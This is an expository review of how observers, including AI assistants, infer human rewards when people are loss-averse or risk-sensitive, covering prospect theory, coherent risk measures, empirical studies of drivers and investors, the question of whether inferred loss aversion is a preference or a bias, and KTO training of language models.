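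The stall example shows how sensitive the answer can be. Suppose an observer knows that β is 0.1, the exponents are 0.88 and v acts on errors, but not whether the person likes or dislikes the stall. The observer takes λ from the literature and attributes the rest of the 90% refusal rate to how the person feels about the stall.

| Assumed λ | Source of the value | Inferred reward for being at the stall |
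|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss aversion | −27 |
| 1.31 | Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis | −11 |
| 1.96 | Brown, Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis | +11 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median | +18 |

An observer trying to infer the reward could conclude that the person likes or dislikes the stall, depending on which of two credible averages for λ the observer uses. Both averages may be wrong for this person, so the observer should measure λ in the same person, using choices whose reward is already known.

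*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured this kind of harm across many biases. It used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Each simulated person planned with one part of the Q-value calculation altered. Some were too optimistic about the odds, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some had what Chan and colleagues call prospect bias, which turned a positive reward r into log(1 + r) and a negative one into −c × log(1 + |r|), where c sets the degree of loss aversion. This transformation acts on each reward, unlike Ratliff and Mazumdar's v.

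The tests used 20 randomly generated decision processes with ten states and two actions. The observer had to find the right reward among 64 candidates, given up to 30 steps of behaviour. When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences were much less accurate, and in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better. This is encouraging for anyone who fits λ roughly, though a rough fit may not be enough in cases like the one at the stall.

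When the observer knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than it would have been from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues attribute this to how much behaviour varies with the reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed. Watching this driver reduced the observer's uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

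Prospect bias was probably the exception because of how they modelled it. A person who transforms each reward and then plans perfectly is a rational person with a different reward, so their behaviour varies with the reward in much the same way. Loss aversion can still be informative in some cases. Suppose the observer does not know whether the prize at the stall is worth 110 or 200 to the person, and the person always takes the better action. A risk-neutral person accepts the bet either way. If v acts on errors, with exponents of 0.88 and a λ of 1.59, the person refuses the bet at 110 and accepts it at 200, so the observer can identify the value from one choice. If the candidates were 90 and 110 instead, the loss-averse person would refuse at both values, while the risk-neutral person would refuse at 90 and accept at 110. Whether a known λ helps therefore depends on which rewards the observer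 is trying to tell apart.

### Whether the assumptions can be avoided

All of these methods assume some link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could also learn this link from behaviour. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Their observer already knows the whole policy, so more behavioural data cannot help.

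Their first result is that any reward is compatible with any policy. For every reward, there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the reward and produces the same actions regardless. Without further assumptions, the person at the stall could be:

- someone who wants money and is loss-averse,
- someone who plans perfectly and dislikes the stall,
- someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit,
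- someone who wants to lose money and always does what serves that aim least.

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in 2000 shrinks as the observer watches the agent in more environments. The ambiguity between reward and risk attitude need not shrink, because each candidate planner can still explain the agent's behavior in every new environment. Acting under this ambiguity can also lead to high regret, because for any policy the observer adopts on the agent's behalf, some reward compatible with the observed behavior makes the regret at least half of the largest possible.

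A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, since a person who perversely works against their own wishes sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this does not help:

1. Any correct explanation contains a planner and a reward, and running one on the other produces the policy. A short program for the explanation is therefore also, with one extra instruction, a short program for the policy.
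2. Given the policy, a few more instructions produce an empty explanation. One says that the person wants nothing and follows this policy. Another says that the person's only wish is to take exactly the actions they do take.
3. The empty explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest correct explanation, whatever that is.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite also takes only a few instructions, so wanting money and wanting to lose it are about equally simple.

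The third step also shows why we can't identify the good explanation by testing how well it predicts new choices. The empty explanations compute the policy from the good one and then relabel the parts, so they make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would endorse is considerably longer than the empty ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice in a well-known pair of gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has yet found a short rule for separating wishes from mistakes, which they consider suggestive but not proof. This argument is less secure than the result about empty explanations because it is mostly qualitative,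 and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

The proof also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable but give no precise test for this. The exclusion seems fair, because designing such a language would only hide the missing assumption inside it.

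A stronger reply is that people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. They are optimistic that a few weak ones would be enough. One candidate is that people are close to noisily rational. Another is that the observer knows the reward in some tasks, and so can learn the planner there and use it to infer the reward elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried both assumptions in 2019 with a neural network as the planner. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over assuming simple noise was very limited, which Shah's group attributed to the network's unreliable planning. Lazzati and Metelli add that the approach needs many demonstrations, possibly from several environments.

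Ratliff and Mazumdar's method makes assumptions of this kind when it fixes the reward, requires v to increase and keeps β positive. The positive β alone rules out the person who works against their own wishes. An observer can learn even from the sure offer of 20 only if people tend to choose what they want when there is no risk. These assumptions seem safe for bets with money, because few people prefer less money. When a driver brakes early, the observer must first decide how bad a near miss is for that driver, and has no equally safe assumption to use.

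## Rival models and tests on people

A driver who brakes early may hate collisions, weigh losses more than gains, or overestimate the chance that the car ahead will stop. The prospect value function v can represent loss aversion, but it uses the true probabilities, so it is less suited to a driver who overestimates the danger. Researchers have proposed several other models of risk attitude, and some have tested them on people.

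### Alternatives to the prospect function

The simplest alternative is the entropic map, which Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted to simulated agents. It values a random outcome Y at

(1/η) × log E[exp(ηY)]

When η is close to zero, this is roughly the expected value plus η/2 times the variance, so a negative η makes the agent cautious. (Shen and colleagues leave out the factor of one half.)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, and a parameter α sets the share of outcomes that count. With an α of 0.8, the worst 80% of outcomes at the stall consist of the 50% chance of losing 100 and 30 percentage points of the 50% chance of winning 110. The average is (0.5 × −100 + 0.3 × 110) / 0.8 = −21.25, so the person refuses the bet. With an α of 1, CVaR equals the expected value. As α approaches zero, only the worst outcome matters.

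CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, the family Singh and colleagues used in their driving study. Coherent risk measures are monotonic and translation invariant, like the valuation functions in Ratliff and Mazumdar's model. Doubling every outcome must also double the valuation, and a combination of two gambles must be worth at least the sum of their separate valuations, which makes diversification attractive.

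Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the lowest expected value over a set of possible probabilities. The model can therefore describe people who dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether the $10 prize is for drawing red or black. If they consider any share of red between 30% and 70% possible in the second urn, the lowest expected value of a draw from it is $3 for either colour, compared with $5 for the first. A model that assigns a single probability to red in the second urn cannot explain both preferences.

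The other candidates are full CPT, which combines v with probability weighting, and Lazzati and Metelli's freely shaped utility of total return.

The next table compares the models after an observer has fitted each one to the same choice. All four value the bet at the stall at −22, so with a β of 0.1 they refuse it nine times out of ten. The fitted parameters are η = −0.0051 for the entropic map, α = 0.80 for CVaR, λ = 1.59 for the prospect function acting on errors with exponents of 0.88, and λ = 2.41 for CPT with its other parameters at their 1992 values. Each entry in the table is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble.

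| Model | Even chance of +11 or −10 | Even chance of +1,100 or −1,000 | 5% chance of winning 1,000 | 5% chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Entropic map | 0.2 | −865 | 10 | −436 |
| CVaR | −2.2 | −220 | 0 | −63 |
| v on errors | −2.2 | −220 | 20 | −56 |
| Full CPT | −2.2 | −220 | 100 | −83 |

An agent using the entropic map accepts the small bet but is extremely cautious about the large one. A smooth utility of wealth has the same problem with stakes, because it also has no kink. CVaR gives the rare win no weight, because a 5% chance of winning falls outside the worst 80% of outcomes. Only CPT overweights both the rare win and the rare loss, as people usually do when told the odds.

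| Model | Loss aversion | Opposite attitudes to gains and losses of money | Overweighting of rare events | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v on errors | Yes, for surprises | No | Losses; gains only with suitable exponents | 3 that affect choices |
| Entropic map | No | No | Losses or gains, but not both | 1 |
| CVaR | No reference point, but a similar effect | No | Losses only | 1 |
| Full CPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5, plus the reference point |
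| Freely shaped utility | Yes, around a fixed total | Yes | No | One for each point on the curve |

The first three models are translation invariant, so they cannot reproduce the reflection effect for even chances.

The prospect function and the coherent risk measures also overlap. If v acts on errors and has exponents of 1 and a λ of at least 1, its valuation meets all the conditions for coherence, so an observer who fits only loss aversion in Ratliff and Mazumdar's model is fitting a coherent risk measure. With exponents below 1, v is convex for losses, where coherence requires it to be concave, and combining two gambles can make them worse.

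The models also differ in how hard they are to compute. The entropic map has an explicit formula and no infinite slope, so it needs no ε. For CVaR, the program must sort the outcomes. For a general coherent risk measure, it must search for the least favourable probabilities, which Singh and colleagues do with linear programming. For a freely shaped utility of total return, it must track how much the agent has earned so far.

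CPT is the most expressive model with a fixed formula, but it is awkward to apply at every step of a decision process. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* proves that its CPT values converge if every reward is at least 1. It needs a second condition to calculate how the values change with the parameters. With an exponent of 0.7, a discount factor of 0.9 and a smallest reward of 1, that condition requires every reward to be below 1.59. Because the reference point is zero and every reward is at least 1, no outcome is a loss and λ disappears from the model.

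### An investment game in a brain scanner

Shen and colleagues tested v on temporal-difference errors with 30 healthy young adults, who played stockbrokers while a scanner recorded their brain activity. On each turn, a person invested 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a stock and then gained or lost in proportion to the investment. The amount also determined the next state. Each person played 80 rounds of three decisions, returning to the start after each round.

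Investing 2 or 3 euros every time led along the most profitable path, with an average return of 90 per round. Investing 0 or 1 led along a path that lost 9.75 on average but had less variable returns. In the last 60 turns, 17 people mainly followed the profitable path, six mainly followed the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

Shen and colleagues fitted three learning models for each person: ordinary Q-learning, a model that applied v to the reward, and a model that applied v to the error. They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The model with v on the reward scored 23 points lower than ordinary Q-learning, and the model with v on the error scored 500 points lower.

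The difference is large partly because Shen and colleagues counted a redundant parameter. When v acts on the reward, doubling both k+ and k− doubles every Q-value, and halving β then restores the same choices. The model therefore needs only six of its seven parameters, but its score includes a penalty for all seven. If the published scores are totals over 30 people with 240 decisions each, the extra penalty accounts for about 164 of the 477 points between the two models, and the model that applies v to the error would still lead by about 313 points without it.

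In this experiment, v improved the fit without separate probability weighting. Most of the fitted exponents were below 1, but Shen and colleagues did not report a version with both exponents fixed at 1, so the comparison cannot show whether fitting people's choices required curvature or only different slopes for good and bad surprises.

The brain recordings also provide some support for the winning model. Its errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that earlier studies had linked to learning from rewards. Its Q-values correlated with activity in the striatum, the cingulate cortex and the insula, while the Q-values from ordinary Q-learning did not correlate with activity in any region, even at a lenient threshold. But activity was lower when Q-values were higher, and the locations differed from those in some earlier studies. The recordings suggest that people take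 risk into account when they value options, but they are weak evidence for a particular formula.

### Following an erratic driver

The ten participants in Singh and colleagues' study drove a simulated car behind another that made a random manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. The lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked with a probability of 30% each, and changed lanes with a probability of 10%. Participants had to follow it closely without hitting it. They knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

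Singh and colleagues fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. For each driver, they inferred both a cost function, based on features such as distance and relative speed, and upper and lower limits on the weight of each manoeuvre. The comparison model used the same features with the true probabilities.

The coherent risk model predicted the distance between the cars more accurately for all ten people. It reduced the error by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of about 11%. The test used new data, so the improvement could not come just from the extra parameters fitting noise. However, when the cars were far apart, the model sometimes predicted that the most cautious driver would brake earlier than that driver did.

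That driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. The fitted model gave the leader's braking a weight between 0.5 and 0.85, although its true probability was 0.3. For another participant, the model gave braking almost no weight, but the weight on acceleration was very uncertain.

The choice of risk model also affected the inferred reward. For the most cautious driver, the weight on not falling too far behind was 0.52 with the coherent model and 0.56 with the risk-neutral one, so the two models differed mostly on risk. For the other participant, the same weight was 0.64 with the coherent model but 0.23 with the risk-neutral one, so an observer using the risk-neutral model would have concluded that this person cared much less about keeping up.

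This model changes the weights of events but has no value function v, so the result supports distorted probabilities, not loss aversion. The distortion may also have been a simple mistake about the odds, because participants had to estimate the frequencies while steering, and a minute of driving includes only about 40 manoeuvres, about 12 of them braking.

### Robots that expect caution

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared full CPT with the noisy-choice rule in three studies. In the first, 30 people answered questions online about a yellow traffic light. They could stop and pay a fee for returning a rental car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions gave this probability, some described what had happened to previous cars, and some gave no information about the risk.

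Most people stopped in every version. When the light turned red 95% of the time, stopping had the higher expected reward, and the two models fitted equally well. When it turned red 5% of the time, accelerating had the higher expected reward, and CPT fitted much better.

This advantage was almost guaranteed, because the noisy-choice rule can never predict that most people will take the worse option, while CPT has five more parameters to fit a single percentage. Kwon and colleagues also invented groups of reckless drivers who ran a light that was almost certain to turn red, and CPT fitted them well too. Its good fit to the cautious drivers is therefore evidence against risk neutrality, but only weak evidence that prospect theory is the right alternative. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

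The second study asked 50 people to choose which of two towers to build from cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21. Most people chose the stable tower, a "suboptimal" choice that earned only one point less on average. CPT again fitted better.

In the third study, ten people built towers with a real robot arm. With the noisy-choice rule, the robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup they wanted. With CPT, it predicted the stable tower, which people built in 75% of trials. Participants finished faster with the CPT robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. This shows that correctly predicting caution helps a robot, but any other model that predicted the stable tower would have helped as much.

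All three studies fitted v and probability weighting together and compared the combination with a model that had neither, so they cannot show whether v alone would have been enough. They also involved single decisions, so none tested how people value a risk that affects later choices.

### Drivers at a roundabout

*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) applied CPT to real traffic. Its data contained 67 encounters between a car entering a roundabout and a car already in it. The task was to predict whether the entering driver would go first or wait.

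Sun and colleagues first used IRL to infer how drivers value speed, smoothness and safety. They then calculated the value of waiting and the value of going first, both when the other car gave way and when it did not. Finally, they fitted an exponent for the value function v and a probability-weighting parameter to the drivers' decisions.

The fitted exponent was 0.98, so the value function v was almost a straight line. The weighting parameter was 0.67, close to the 1992 estimates of 0.61 and 0.69. Every outcome counted as a gain, so the study could not measure loss aversion. In the fitted model, these drivers differed from risk-neutral ones almost entirely because of probability weighting.

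Even this conclusion depends on how Sun and colleagues estimated the probabilities. Nobody knows what chance a driver assigned to the other car giving way, so they calculated it with a fixed formula from the two cars' arrival times. If the formula gives probabilities that are too extreme, a weighting parameter below 1 can correct them even if drivers judge the true odds accurately. (The published equation also attaches the weight for the other car giving way to the outcome in which it does not. If this is more than a misprint, the fitted parameter is harder still to interpret.)

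The CPT model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based on arrival times alone. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference may be only three encounters. Sun and colleagues did not test a risk-neutral model with the same inferred reward, so we can't tell whether the weighting improved the predictions.

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, a later paper by Ran Tian and two of the same researchers, simulates two agents that avoid each other in a room. It fixes the exponent of v in advance. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral method. But the two methods also made different assumptions about how each agent predicts the other, so CPT may not explain all of the improvement.

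The paper proposed learning from real drivers as the next step. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) did this in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*. They kept the part about how many steps ahead drivers reason about each other but went back to expected reward, so their results on real traffic do not test prospect theory.

### Prospect theory against flexible models

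Comparison with a risk-neutral model is an easy test for prospect theory. A harder test is whether it predicts choices as well as a model that can take almost any shape. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They built theories of choice into neural networks so that a program could search for the best curve within each theory, instead of assuming a formula such as a power function.

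The search rediscovered ideas from earlier theories but also produced a more accurate model. This supports prospect theory's general ideas more than the claim that it is the best available description. An IRL observer with enough data should therefore not expect the four parameters of v to capture everything systematic in people's choices.

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin (2019) presented a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems and argued that standard machine learning needs very large samples because people choose so noisily. Few observers have that much data. Shen and colleagues, for example, had 240 decisions per person. When data are scarce, a psychological theory can partly compensate by ruling out implausible curves.

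The roundabout study shows that a flexible model trained on little data can generalize poorly. Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network, which predicted 97% of decisions correctly when the training and test sets contained different moments from the same encounters. When the test set contained only new encounters, its accuracy fell to 65%, below that of the simple arrival-time rule.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports, however, that fairly generic machine-learning models outperformed psychological theories in one prediction contest after training on only 210 pairs of gambles. It recommends combining the two approaches. An observer could do this by starting from the prospect function and changing its shape only where the data strongly support a change.

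### Described and experienced risks

Most estimates of prospect theory's parameters come from experiments in which researchers tell people the odds. An agent in a decision process often has to learn the odds from experience, and people who learn them that way treat rare events differently.

In a 2004 experiment, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave one group written descriptions of gambles. Another group learned about the same gambles by pressing buttons and seeing sample outcomes. Of the people who read the odds, 48% preferred a 10% chance of winning 32 to a sure 3, compared with 20% of those who sampled. For losses, 36% of the people who read the odds preferred a 10% chance of losing 32 to a sure loss of 3, compared with 72% of those who sampled. In both cases, the people who sampled behaved as if the rare event mattered less.

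Part of the explanation is that people take small samples. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 48% chance of never seeing a win. They may then put a sensible value on the outcomes they saw.

How people learn can also reduce the influence of rare events. Suppose a risk-neutral agent repeatedly takes the 10% chance of winning 32 and moves its Q-value halfway towards each result. A win raises the Q-value sharply, but a few tries without a win bring it back down. The Q-value averages 3.2 in the long run but is above 3 only about 28% of the time, so the agent usually prefers the sure 3. An observer who assumed the agent had finished learning would infer risk aversion for gains, although the agent has a linear value function, no loss aversion and no probability weighting.

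This matters when an observer takes parameters from the literature. In the online version of Kwon and colleagues' study of cup towers, people learned the chance of a collapse from videos in which one in five unstable towers stayed up. The table shows how many guaranteed points the unstable tower is worth under models with the standard 1992 parameter values, compared with 20 for the stable one.

| Model | Value of the unstable tower | Predicted choice |
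|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 21.0 | Unstable |
| v on points, true probabilities | 16.9 | Stable |
| v on errors | 8.0 | Stable |
| Full CPT | 22.8 | Unstable |

Full CPT is the most complete model here, but with its standard parameters it predicts the choice that most people rejected. It overweights the 20% chance of success, giving it a weight of 0.26, as people tend to do when they read the odds. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the parameters to their participants' choices. People may also have disliked seeing a tower collapse, regardless of the points, so the example does not prove that they underweighted the chance of success.

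The difference between described and experienced risks may also explain the exponents in the investment game. When v acts on errors, an exponent below 1 makes the agent underweight rare wins, whereas the 1992 weighting function overweights them. But Shen and colleagues' participants learned from experience, and people who learn this way often underweight rare events. The exponents may therefore suit that task but not a written gamble. They could also partly reflect how quickly participants learned, since a high learning rate has a similar effect.

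Ratliff and Mazumdar's method is more prone to this confusion than Shen and colleagues' analysis. It computes the Q-values of an agent that has finished learning and knows the true transition probabilities, so the fitted v includes any effect of small samples or recent luck. Shen and colleagues updated the Q-values after each outcome a person saw. If the person is new to a task, an observer should do the same, or tell the person the odds and accept that the fitted parameters apply to described risks.

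## Whether inferred loss aversion is a preference or an error

An accurate model of a person's choices doesn't settle how a system should choose on that person's behalf. Suppose an assistant has inferred that the person at the stall wants money and applies v to each sum, with exponents of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. The stall offers an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, and the assistant must accept or decline.

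If the assistant maximises the reward alone, accepting is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = +50, so it accepts. If it maximises v, accepting is worth 0.5 × 105.9 − 0.5 × 129.5 = −11.8, so it declines. An assistant that declined the same offer every week for a year would cost the person 2,600 on average and spare them about a 1% chance of ending the year with a loss.

An assistant that ignores v can still be careful with risk by maximising the expected utility of the person's total wealth instead of the expected reward. With logarithmic utility, it would accept this bet for anyone with more than 200 and decline it for anyone with less. The dispute is only about whether losses deserve extra weight because they are losses.

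### The argument from description

Suppose the person has 100, and the stall owner rewords the offer. The person puts the 100 on the counter and can either take it back or swap it for an even chance of 300 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same as before. But if the person now thinks of the 100 as gone, y0 is −100 and no outcome is a loss. Swapping has a value of 0.5 × 300^0.88 = 75.7, and taking the 100 back has a value of 57.5, so an assistant that maximises v now accepts the swap. With a λ of 1 it would accept under both descriptions, so loss aversion causes the reversal.

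The argument for removing loss aversion generalises from cases like this:

1. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on how someone describes it.
2. A new description does not change what the person ends up with.
3. Only what the person ends up with can be a reason to prefer one option to another.

If all three premises are true, the extra weight on losses does not reflect any reason the person has, and the assistant should drop it.

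The first premise is true of some people. In the 1979 experiment, a change of wording moved most people from the sure amount to the gamble. However, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave undergraduates and MBA students choices with real losses, and most behaved as if they ignored the wording and considered only the net payment. An assistant would find little loss aversion to remove in these people. Reference points can also come from what a person owns, expects or needs, and a seller cannot change those by rewording an offer.

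The second premise holds for money, unless a feeling of loss is part of what the person ends up with. The third premise is the weakest. Suppose two people both end the month with 900, but one started with 1,000 and the other with 800. The first may have signed a lease that only someone with 1,000 can afford. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the broken lease is part of the outcome, so ordinary utility accounts for it without λ. But if the outcome can include what happened to the person on the way to 900, it could also include the fall from 1,000, which the person may care about.

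The argument therefore shows that wording alone shouldn't change a choice, but it doesn't show that a real loss should count the same as an equal gain. An assistant could accept the argument and still respect loss aversion by measuring every offer from an actual amount, such as the money the person had that morning. It would then decline the stall's bet under both descriptions.

Economists who evaluate policies face the same choice. Reck and Seibold (2026) studied how German workers use the official retirement age as a reference point in deciding when to retire. In their framework, the effects of a policy that count towards welfare depend on whether reference dependence is a bias. Behaviour alone does not show whether it is a bias, so they treat this as a value judgment that the analyst must make alongside the estimates.

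### How losses feel

The best reason to keep loss aversion may be that losing 100 feels worse than winning 100 feels good, and an assistant should care how the person feels. This argument assumes that λ measures feelings, but λ is inferred from choices, which depend on how people expect to feel, and that can differ from how they actually feel.

*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer et al., 2006) compared how people expect to feel after gains and losses with how they actually feel. In the first study, people received $5 and played a card-guessing game that left them $4 up or $4 down. Others watched a computer play the same game and predicted how they would have felt. The forecasters expected a loss to change their mood more than a gain would. Among those who played, the winners were no happier than the losers.

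In the second study, 51 students received $5 and predicted how they would feel if a coin toss won them another $5 or cost them $3. They expected the smaller loss to affect them more than the larger gain. After the toss, the winners felt about as good as they had predicted, while the losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. The losers had expected to think mostly about their disappointment, but most of them thought about the $2 they still had.

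These results weaken the argument from feelings. If a loss and a gain of the same size affect people equally, the λ for feelings is 1, and the assistant should accept the bet at the stall, since it should decline only if λ is above 2^0.88 = 1.84. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report more generally that people in many settings overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to future events. In a review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) add that happiness after wins and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion people show when they choose. The review relies partly on the same experiments, but it suggests that an assistant should not treat a λ inferred from choices as a measure of suffering.

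The stakes in both studies were only a few dollars of the experimenters' money, so the losers could easily console themselves. Kermer and colleagues accept that some losses may hurt more than equal gains please, but they expect people to overestimate how much those losses will hurt too. They did not measure how people feel while they wait for the outcome, and worry during the wait is real even when the person is wrong about how a loss will feel. The assistant has some control over these feelings. If it took the weekly bets and reported only the yearly total, the person would hear of a loss about once in a hundred years.

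The studies also assume that people refuse bets because of how they expect to feel. Someone who would still refuse after learning about the forecasting error has some other reason, and the studies do not show that refusing for that reason is a mistake.

### Measuring with one theory and deciding with another

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a compromise in which decision analysts use prospect theory to infer what a person wants from their answers, and expected utility to recommend a course of action. The analyst accounts for loss aversion and probability weighting when interpreting the answers but leaves them out when making the recommendation.

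Their method corrects answers to the standard gamble, a common question in medicine. A patient compares living with an illness for certain with a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise causes death. The analyst varies p until the patient finds the two equally good. If death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1, expected utility theory implies that the illness has utility U = p.

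Now suppose the patient takes life with the illness as the reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U. In this model v is linear in utility, so the patient is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w+(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w−(1 − p) × U

Solving for U gives the corrected utility:

U = w+(p) / [w+(p) + λ × w−(1 − p)]

The table shows the correction with the 1992 estimates. The middle columns apply each part of it alone.

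| Stated probability p | Loss aversion only | Probability weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The correction can reverse a medical recommendation. Suppose a patient says they would accept a risky operation only if it had at least a 90% chance of curing them, and a surgeon offers one that cures 80% of patients and kills the rest. The patient's answer implies refusal. But the corrected utility of living with the illness is only 0.65, below the operation's expected utility of 0.80, so the analyst would recommend the operation. This prevents a mistake if the patient's caution was a bias, but if it was a preference, the analyst has advised the patient to take an unwanted 20% risk of death.

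Analysts can also hold p fixed and ask for the gamble's certainty equivalent, which usually gives different utilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that this discrepancy disappeared after they corrected the utilities from both methods. This is the evidence for the correction, and it supports prospect theory as a description of the answers, but it does not establish that expected utility is the right guide to action, as decision analysts generally assume.

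The result also depends on the reference point. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) tested three versions on 45 healthy people who valued six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis. If the patient sees every outcome as a gain from death, a stated probability of 0.90 becomes a utility of 0.71. If the patient sees every outcome as a loss from full health, it becomes 0.83, and the analyst would advise against the operation after all.

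The version based on gains agreed best with a method that asks how many years of life people would give up for full health. Van Osch and colleagues still favoured the version with both gains and losses, arguing that loss aversion also inflates the results of the years-of-life method, because giving up years feels like a loss. Their argument is plausible, but it means they chose the correction on theoretical grounds rather than because it fitted the data best.

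It may be better to ask questions that need no correction. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) asked 65 economics students five kinds of question. Prospect theory made the answers more consistent than expected utility did when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. An analyst could therefore ask a patient to choose between a 35% chance of living with the illness and a chance r of full health, with death as the other outcome in both cases. If the patient is indifferent when r is 0.28, the utility of the illness is 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.80, without any assumption about λ.

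The 2001 proposal applies only when the analyst cannot hold an interactive session to correct the person's biases, but an assistant can usually talk to the person it acts for. At the stall, it could show the person both descriptions of the bet and the likely total for a year, then ask again. If the person still declined, the assistant would have good reason to treat the loss aversion as a preference. It would have much less reason to override their choice using a median λ from 1992, particularly since the λ it inferred may partly reflect a dislike of the stall.

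### Training language models on gains and losses

Some researchers use a prospect function as the objective a machine maximises. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains language models on single responses that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. The more common Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled.

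KTO compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The reward for a response is

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

The value of the response is

v = λD × σ(β(r − z0)) if the response is desirable

v = λU × σ(β(z0 − r)) if it is undesirable

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training minimises a loss equal to the average of λD − v over desirable responses and λU − v over undesirable ones, which makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

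The reference point z0 is the average of r over the responses that the model being trained would generate. A desirable response counts as a gain only if its r is above this average. Computing the average exactly is slow, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts and replaces any negative estimate with zero. With β = 0.1 and z0 = 1, a desirable response has a value of 0.55 when r is 3 and 0.95 when r is 30, and raising r further increases the value only slightly.

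KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and S-shape but replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable. It also leaves out probability weighting, because people do not see the full range of responses a model could give. The weights on desirable and undesirable responses, λD and λU, are both 1 by default, so KTO has no loss aversion. When one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that desirable responses have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

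They trained one language model with several versions of the method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two standard tests, with λU fixed at 1.

| Training method | School mathematics | Difficult reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line for v | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λD = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
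| KTO with λD = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

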